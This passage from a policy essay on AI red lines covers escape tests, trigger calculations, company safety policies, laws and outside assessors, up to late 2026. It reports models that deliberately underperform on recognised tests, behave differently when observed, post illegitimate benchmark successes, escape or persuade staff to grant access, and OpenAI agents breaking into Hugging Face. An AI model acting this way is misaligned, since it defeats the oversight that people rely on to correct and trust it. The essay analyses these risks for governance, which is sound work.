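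If all 300 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be about 1 per cent. At that rate, a company running 10,000 sessions a day could have 100 escapes a day if the model tried in every session. The test shows whether the model can escape when told to, but not how often it would try unprompted.

The finished line also covers only one kind of escape. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes a meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025, where one concern was that a model without access to outside computers might persuade people to get it that access. Testers could have colleagues play employees, but they would test only the tricks they had thought of. A test of copying also would not detect a hospital's growing dependence on its letter model.

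The policy should therefore keep the original slogan as a statement of purpose. Passing the test shouldn't be enough to permit deployment, and an engineer who finds another way for the model to escape should be able to stop the system.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* calls for a much stricter standard, under which developers must show with high confidence, before deployment, that their systems will not cross the line. The post concedes that the developers of many current language models "probably" cannot do this, so the standard, taken literally, would keep many existing chatbots off the market. A series of failed escape attempts is much weaker evidence, but developers can produce it today and partly compensate with a larger safety margin.

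### When the test gives the wrong answer

Testers may fail to draw out some of a model's abilities, so a developer can assume the model is, say, one and a half times as capable as its score suggests.

A model that recognises the test and deliberately does badly is harder to allow for, because its score could be near zero whatever its ability. The Future Society reports that advanced systems have already behaved differently when they knew someone was observing them. Testers can train the model on similar tasks to bring out hidden ability, and compare its score with its performance in everyday work. If the model shows signs of having recognised the test, they should treat the result as void, not as a pass.

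Scores can also be too high. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), METR reviewed runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16 per cent of them illegitimate. A model that seems to complete half of such tasks may therefore legitimately complete only 42 per cent, which would put it below a red line set at 50 per cent. Testers have to read what the model did as well as record its score.

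Developers have their own reasons to game a red line. A company could do so by testing an early version of a model, or by no longer looking for dangerous abilities once the model passes. One recommendation from the London meeting was that, before deployment, developers make tamper-proof commitments about a system's capabilities and limits. If the commitment also fixed the test and the passing score, the company couldn't change either after seeing the result. An outside evaluator could keep the test tasks secret so that the company couldn't train the model on them.

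### How far below the line to set a trigger

A model can cross a red line months before the next test detects it, so a developer can also set an early-warning trigger, a lower value at which it starts to prepare or test more often. In 2023, Anthropic similarly promised to define thresholds and "warning sign evaluations" for its fourth safety level before training models at the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company's May 2025 policy contained high-level thresholds but not the detailed evaluations.

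An illustrative calculation shows how much margin a developer needs below its red line. Suppose the developer forbids any model with a time horizon of 40 hours or more at a 50 per cent success rate. Time horizons double every four months, tests are six months apart, and the tests understate the time horizon by a factor of 1.5.

In six months the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.83. Multiplying by 1.5 for the testers' error gives about 4.24. A model's true horizon just before the next test could therefore be 4.24 times the last reading, so the developer needs a trigger at 40 ÷ 4.24, or about 9.4 hours.

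The trigger is *L* ÷ (*e* × 2^(*G*/*D*)), where *L* is the line, *e* the testers' error, *G* the gap between tests and *D* the doubling time. The table keeps the line at 40 hours and the error at 1.5.

| Doubling time | Gap between tests | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6 months | 14.7 hours |
| 4 months | 6 months | 9.4 hours |
| 3.5 months | 6 months | 8.1 hours |
| 4 months | 2 months | 18.9 hours |
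| 4 months | 6 months, plus 2 months to prepare safeguards | 6.7 hours |

METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months, and *METR Time Horizons* puts it at about 3.5 months for more recent models. The developer has more control over how often it tests than over the doubling time. Testing every two months instead of every six doubles the trigger to 18.9 hours, so fewer harmless models set it off.

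The calculation ignores the uncertainty in each reading. Metavert reports that METR put the horizon of the best public models in early 2026 at about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 61 hours. A developer with that reading would know that its model had probably passed the 9.4-hour trigger but could not rule out that the model had also passed the 40-hour line.

METR judged that companies' best internal models were probably already at 16 hours or more. With a doubling time of four months, a model line that started at 16 hours in March would reach 40 hours by the end of August. A company that chose this limit in the spring could have faced a decision about it before autumn.

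A fixed line can therefore go out of date quickly, so the policy should set a review date and keep the old line in force until a new one replaces it. If the company loosens the line, it should publish its evidence that the old one was too strict.

Some experts at the London meeting had a more basic objection. They argued that any limit on AI helping to improve AI is arbitrary, because this is already happening and the process is continuous. The choice of 40 hours is arbitrary, but so is a speed limit. Concorde's regulators also assumed an arbitrary round number, and it still gave manufacturers a definite limit to design to.

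### The twofold speed-up

Anthropic has set a numerical threshold at the point where AI causes a sustained doubling in the speed of research. The worry is that AI systems that help build their successors could improve faster than people can develop safeguards. In 2026 the company came close enough to this threshold that its exact wording mattered.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up research, but put the gain below twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version gave a central estimate just below two and called exceeding two "plausible", although Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than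 "less than two". A threshold encourages this kind of reporting because a company can describe both 1.2 and 1.97 as below a limit of two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

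Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an eleven-week investigation inside the company. It concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

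On METR's main measure, an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

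The system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, had given an acceleration of 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic has not released. An outsider who tested only public models would therefore have underestimated the acceleration.

METR's "twice as fast" estimate is compatible with the card's floor of 1.5, but it compares current progress with progress in an earlier period, whatever caused the change. The threshold covers only the part of the change that AI causes. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) indicates that the company's August assessment compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI.

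METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the rate of progress has gone from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase, and without AI the rate would now be 1.2. As a rough estimate, AI has therefore multiplied the rate by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. Using METR's low and high figures of 1.3 and 3 in place of 2 gives about 1.2 and 2.1.

On this calculation, Anthropic is probably below the threshold, but the evidence doesn't rule out that it has crossed it. The true figure would be higher if AI was already speeding up research in the earlier period, as it probably was to some extent. It would be lower if the index exaggerates real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, which METR acknowledges is possible.

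Other evidence is even harder to interpret. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further improvement. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR regards these answers as very weak evidence.

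Individuals can see a large gain while the company sees a much smaller one. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast. METR (2026) also distinguishes speed from value in a survey of AI users, because people may spend the time they save on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) found that the company's survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

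Anthropic did not declare the "dramatic acceleration" threshold crossed after METR's investigation. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and the company's policy, it had already been crossed. On the day of publication, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he promises a report within weeks on where the company stands against its policy.

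Outsiders cannot settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the material was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason, but it means an outside evaluator needs both access to the data and the authority to say whether a company has crossed a line.

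A clearer threshold would specify the index, the baseline period and the number of months that count as "sustained". It could also drop the requirement that AI be the cause. Rapid progress leaves people less time to prepare whether it comes from AI or better human ideas, and the total rate is much easier to measure. The drawback is that a threshold on the total rate would treat a temporary burst of human ingenuity like the start of a runaway process, which is possible with AI because AI-driven progress can speed up further progress. The total rate still seems the better trigger for closer investigation.

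### Proposals for shared lines

A company that stops at its own line may fall behind competitors that have none, so scientists and campaigners have proposed lines for everyone.

In March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their statement proposed red lines against systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval and help, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on their own. Another covered systems that could mislead their developers about whether they might cross the other lines. The statement set no numerical values. Its line on self-improvement also differs from Anthropic's threshold. The Indian Express reports that human researchers remain in control of Anthropic's development process, so even a tenfold speed-up could stay within the Beijing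 line if people continued to approve and assist the work.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations supported it at the launch. It calls for the lines to be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", but leaves governments to choose them, and its supporters may have very different limits in mind. Broad wording makes it easier to gather support but postpones the hardest part of the negotiation.

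Participants at the London meeting tried to make the idea more specific by discussing lines in seven areas, from manipulation to autonomous weapons, but did not reach full consensus. One proposal would bar a system from public release if it could shift beliefs on a scale that threatens the autonomy of "a large proportion of users". The proposal does not specify that proportion, but The Future Society suggests a suitable kind of test, which compares what people can do alone, what they can do with AI and what AI can do by itself. Participants also expected governments to claim national security exemptions, and thought any universal line on loss of control would first require coordination between the United States and China.

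On 30 November 2026, a month before the Global Call's deadline, Amodei was still arguing for legislation. WPXI reports that he wants to stop companies from training or deploying a model past set capability thresholds unless they have made "corresponding improvements in safety and security". Government agencies or organisations they license would test the models, and evaluators inside each company would have access similar to an employee's. The proposal would provide an outside tester and a definite consequence, but legislators would still have to choose the thresholds and decide what counts as a "corresponding" improvement.

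## What holds an organisation to its red lines

A company can write a clear red line, mean to keep it, and still cross or rewrite it a few years later. By the time the line matters, the company may have spent billions of dollars on a model and may already have received most of what it hoped to gain by making the promise.

### Why a sincere promise can fail

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that limiting one's own options can be an advantage. One of his examples is a company's right to be sued. He wrote that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise", because people are more willing to do business with a company they can take to court.

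Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a promise can fail even if the person making it is rational and never changes her goals. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Suppose a government doesn't want houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build dams there. If people build houses anyway, the government's best choice is then to build the dams. People foresee this, so they build houses despite the announcement.

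An AI developer can face the same problem. Suppose it promises never to release a model that helps novices make biological weapons. In response, safety-minded researchers join the company, and legislators decide that a law can wait. Three years later the developer has such a model, and keeping the promise would cost it $500 million in sales. The researchers have already done their work and the legislators have waited, so the developer gains little more by keeping its promise. If the researchers and legislators had foreseen this, they would not have believed the developer, even if it was sincere when it made the promise.

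A developer may keep its promise to observe its red lines to protect its reputation, since people will be less likely to believe its next promise if it breaks this one. Reputation is a weaker restraint if the developer thinks the next few models will permanently decide who leads the industry.

Holden Karnofsky proposed a common form for AI promises in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The developer commits to having specified safeguards in place if a model gains a specified dangerous capability, and to delaying deployment or development if they aren't ready. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. But a developer gives up almost nothing when it signs, and has to make all the sacrifices later, when it will be most tempted to back out.

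### When it pays to keep a line

Consider a company that cares only about money. It will keep its red line if

*p* × *F* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance that someone detects a breach, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from crossing.

Suppose the developer of Model K could earn $500 million by secretly relaxing its checks on new users, which would take the risk above its own limit. If the chance of detection is 40 per cent, the penalty has to exceed $500 million ÷ 0.4, or $1.25 billion. A fine of $1 million would be a trivial business expense. A fine of 3 per cent on a turnover of $50 billion comes to $1.5 billion, which is enough, though not by much:

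| Penalty if caught | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Exceeds $500 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 40% | $0.4 million | No |
| $1.5 billion | 40% | $600 million | Yes |
| $1.5 billion | 30% | $450 million | No |
| $750 million | 40% | $300 million | No |
| $800 million, plus the $500 million gained | 40% | $520 million | Yes |

The last row shows why it helps if a court can confiscate profits. The fine itself then needs to exceed only $750 million.

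Penalties also include losses such as customers leaving or engineers resigning. The gain can also be more than money. An executive who sincerely thinks her rivals are reckless will see staying ahead of them as good for the world, and a fine won't change her mind.

A company also has a cheaper option than crossing its line in secret, which is to change the line in public.

### How Anthropic's line moved

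Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. The changelog in the later Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, lists what changed along the way:

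| Version | What became looser | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A general argument that a model is far enough from a threshold replaced tests specified in advance; the interval for full assessments went from three months to six | Fixed tests can miss new risks, and frequent testing left no time to improve the tests |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Anthropic no longer had to define the next safety level's tests before building models at the current one | Thresholds do not fall neatly into levels |
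| 2.2, May 2025 | The third level's security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main threat came from large numbers of users |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic stopped promising to meet the full safety standard whatever its competitors did | One company cannot control the industry's total risk |

Some revisions tightened the policy. In 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and in 2025 it added one for help to state weapons programmes. Each reason in the table is defensible on its own. The timing is harder to defend, since Anthropic narrowed the third level's security standard in the same month it first had to apply that level.

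Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations alone. It still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has catastrophic risk under control, and it will then match them. Neither promise would therefore apply if even one competitor had an equally capable model without having catastrophic risk under control.

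In explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) said the old policy had partly worked, because it led the company to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. But the thresholds proved ambiguous. Once models passed the quick biology tests, Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Slower laboratory studies finished after more powerful models had come out. Governments had not stepped in as Anthropic had hoped, and the security needed for the highest levels was, according to a RAND report it cites, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined those levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would betray the policy's intent.

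Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, defended the revision. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that, without firm thresholds, the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) keeps an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### Does a lone pause make things worse?

Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. The careful developer also loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models.

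A careful developer's pause could make the world less safe, but the existence of careless rivals isn't enough to make it so. Suppose the developer's next model would carry a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and three rivals' models carry 2 per cent each, or about 6 per cent together. A pause removes the 1 per cent, so it makes the world less safe only if it pushes the rivals' combined risk above 7 per cent, perhaps because they win the developer's customers and spend the money on moving faster. If the rivals would move just as fast either way, the pause lowers the total risk.

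However, Anthropic's own chief executive says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, other companies become much more interested in that practice. If so, a pause might also attract recruits and imitators. Amodei adds in a footnote that this "race to the top" still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, which makes losing the lead less damaging than the argument for version 3.0 suggests.

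Every developer can also tell itself that its rivals are the careless ones. If they all reason this way, nobody pauses, even if each would prefer that everyone did. Promises that depend on what competitors do could solve this, but only if the companies can check on each other. Version 3.0 removed Anthropic's obligation to act alone but has not stopped it from doing so. In late November 2026, the company delayed a training run on its own initiative.

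### OpenAI and Google

In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI replaced its earlier rule against releasing models above "medium" risk with a test of whether the safeguards are good enough. Before deploying a model with "High" capability, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For "Critical" capability, it also requires them during development.

The 2025 version also has an escape clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to remain more protective than the other developer. The public notice makes this clause easier to check than Anthropic's, because outsiders would know when OpenAI had used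 it. But OpenAI makes each judgement itself, and the clause allows it to lower its standard because a rival has behaved badly.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the 2025 version no longer required safety tests of some fine-tuned models, and that OpenAI had left this out of its list of changes.

Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI announced another rewrite of its framework in August 2026, when its models were approaching or crossing the existing thresholds. That is a bad time to choose new thresholds, although a rewrite can make a framework stricter, and OpenAI says it is applying tougher safeguards than before.

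In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google set red lines on uses of AI, promising not to build it for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025, it replaced these prohibitions with principles that favour projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Human Rights Watch responded that the change showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law.

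All three companies were free to change their lines at any time. Anthropic requires its board to approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but a new version can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it. A company could make its lines harder to change by giving several months' notice and refusing to apply a looser line to any model already in training. It would then have to argue for the change before it knew which model would benefit.

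### The Pentagon dispute

In the same week that Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise, it kept a different red line at considerable cost.

Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense in July 2025. The company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February, the day version 3.0 took effect, he gave Anthropic three days to accept those terms.

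The government had a serious argument against a supplier having its own veto. Elected officials and the courts decide what the military may do, and a veto could interfere with a lawful operation. Anthropic replied that current models were too unreliable to control weapons on their own, and that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's June essay, gives the example of a system that works out the most private details of citizens' lives from widely available information. Each item may be lawful to collect, so "any lawful use" might not rule out such a system.

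Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage military systems. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. The agreement allowed all lawful uses, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it reflected similar limits.

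Anthropic sued in two courts in March. Its executives told the court in California that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the president's order and Hegseth's designation, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. After the two rulings, Anthropic was still barred from defence contracts but could work with other government agencies.

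The dispute shows that a company can keep a red line when doing so is expensive. This line was easier to keep than the promise to pause because it covered two named uses, so nobody had to decide whether an ambiguous test result had crossed a threshold. Once the argument was public, people would also almost certainly have noticed if Anthropic had dropped the line.

But the largest penalty, a government blacklist, was for keeping the line, so *G* in the formula above has to include whatever the company avoids by giving in. A rival also took the business at once, as one would expect from Anthropic's argument about lone pauses.

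### What the law adds

Legislators can change the calculation by raising the penalty or the chance of detection. They can also let an official stop a deployment, which removes the gain.

| Law | Duty | Trigger | Maximum penalty | Start | Can it stop a deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | Yes |
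| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents | Models above 10²⁶ operations; the main duties need revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same; report incidents within 72 hours | Large frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 | No |
| California's unfair competition law | No unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | Any business | $2,500 per violation, plus repayment | Long in force | A judge can order changes |

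Only the European law gives a regulator direct power over a deployment. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, and can fine it for refusing. But developers don't need permission before a release, and one that withdrew a model from Europe might still use it elsewhere. The three per cent fine is a maximum. If the Commission usually fined companies half of that, the developer in the earlier example would be better off crossing its line.

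SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require a company to publish its own policy and follow it. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but at $1 million per violation, it would take 1,250 violations to reach the $1.25 billion in the example. A company can also escape the duty by changing its policy. SB 53 lets a developer revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

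A company may also write a separate, narrower policy for the regulator. thezvi criticises Anthropic for producing a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which he regards as the real policy. Anthropic says it wants to keep the scaling policy focused on the most important risks and cover legal requirements in other documents. That is reasonable, but it makes the scaling policy's more ambitious promises harder to enforce.

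Legislators in both states had considered stronger rules. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 banned the release of models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and lowered the fines. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety and testing obligations, the year before he signed SB 53, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). The law firm also reports that the state's attorney general planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". These hires could deter violations more than a slightly larger fine would, because they raise the chance of detection.

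Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, and Amodei groups it with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as transparency legislation. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, took a different approach. Developers could choose to have a state-approved private body certify their models, which would help protect them if someone later sued over an injury. A developer that didn't want this protection could ignore the bill.

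### Holding a company to its public statements

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, tests whether older laws can enforce safety promises. The state is suing under its unfair competition law and for public nuisance, which is conduct that endangers the wider community. It alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing, and that this led to the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

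California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that no court has yet ruled on the claims.

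The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents in the complaint as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, but courts may count differently, for example by the number of people misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change its practices, and only those two remedies could affect a company of this size.

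If California wins, companies will have a stronger reason to keep their promises but also a reason to make fewer, because a developer that never claims to test its models safely is harder to accuse of deception. SB 53 partly prevents this by requiring large developers to publish something.

### A voluntary accord and a request for binding rules

On 29 September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". It has had some influence, since ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that its new outside assessments support its commitments under the accord.

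InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news article, reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that the public would be at risk if even one company broke its voluntary commitments. On 30 November he proposed five principles for federal law. He called for outside testing, evaluators inside each company and a power to block models whose capabilities exceed their safeguards. Developers would also have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and to wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to help build its successors.

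The blocking power addresses the argument against pausing alone, because a law that stops every American developer at the same point doesn't give the lead to the least careful of them. The law would not bind Chinese companies, so Amodei also wants stricter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. In Schelling's terms, he is asking for his company to be easier to sue. Complying with the new rules would not protect developers from existing liability for harm, and states could pass stricter rules.

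The waiting period also lets outsiders compare what Amodei recommends with what his company does. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day waiting period, while the shortest he proposes for the law is 60 days. A company that waited 60 days alone would give its rivals that time to gain on it, so the difference is consistent with his case for legislation, but it also shows how much of the plan depends on Congress.

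Critics disagree about what is missing. thezvi supports the proposals but doubts that a law could specify risk reports well enough to stop an unwilling company from gaming them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he gives no test for deciding this.

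The details of any blocking power will matter as much as its existence. In June Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which a regulator can ground. In the autumn, during a dispute over a leaked draft bill, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team described a slower procedure, in which the Commerce Department would ask a federal court to block a model, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment (quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Involving a court protects developers from political favouritism, a real danger after the Pentagon dispute, but a model could do a great deal of harm while lawyers prepare their arguments.

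The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a similar weakness in another proposed federal framework. The framework would require a government centre called CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release, but CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI were understaffed, models could therefore be released before it had finished evaluating them.

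### Boards that can refuse

A company's board can overrule executives who want a launch. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced terms that let the board committee overseeing OpenAI's safety decisions halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. This power is stronger than most boards have, and OpenAI cannot easily remove it by editing a policy.

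Anthropic's board has a narrower role in ordinary decisions. Under version 3.0, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually receive a Risk Report after executives have approved it. They must approve it too only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are just as dangerous. A veto is sensible here because that argument is the easiest to abuse. However, the executives who want to proceed write the first account of how much they are relying on it.

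A board may be unable to use its formal powers. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Directors who blocked a valuable launch could face similar pressure from staff and investors, although OpenAI's board was not enforcing a red line. A regulator is less exposed to pressure from staff because it doesn't depend on the company's employees to keep operating.

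### Evaluators on the inside

Outside evaluators usually can't block a launch, but they can make a breach harder to hide. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", partly so they could check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

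On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

| Assessor | Subject | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview and can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed |
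| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Assessors now get much more access than outsiders used to. They can see unreleased models, source code and training data if their task requires it, and Apollo's six-person team will work inside OpenAI for four months. But they still can't see everything an employee can. Employees can read internal messages and talk to any colleague, while no assessor has access to the company's Slack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation, so an employee who wants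 to report a broken rule is unlikely to do it that way.

Even when a conversation is approved, Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, as thezvi explains. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack before the company fired him, thinks OpenAI is walking back an "awkward overpromise". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate.

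Time also limits outside investigations. Mother Jones reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident.

Broader access would make penalties more effective. If assessors raised the chance of detecting a breach from 20 to 40 per cent, the expected cost of a $1.5 billion fine would rise from $300 million to $600 million, and the developer that stood to gain $500 million from a breach would keep to its red line. But this requires someone to look for breaches, and thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessors is tasked with checking whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list.

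## Evidence from spaceflight, defence, environmental review and clinical trials

Most of the laws and outside assessors that might hold AI developers to their red lines are too new to judge. For decades, people in other fields have written down risks before going ahead, and inquiries and researchers have sometimes checked whether these records changed any decisions.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Two rubber O-rings should have sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets, but hot gas leaked through. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* shows that NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had documented problems with these joints since 1977.

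In a test that year, the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed, and a NASA engineer called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring, which the designers had not expected. In December 1982 NASA concluded that it could not rely on the second ring as a backup. Its rules required such systems to survive a single failure, but officials waived the rule for this joint in March 1983, days before the next launch.

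The engineers then worked out how much damage they could accept. They calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed, which left a margin of about 5 per cent. On a flight in April 1985, a ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and only the backup ring held.

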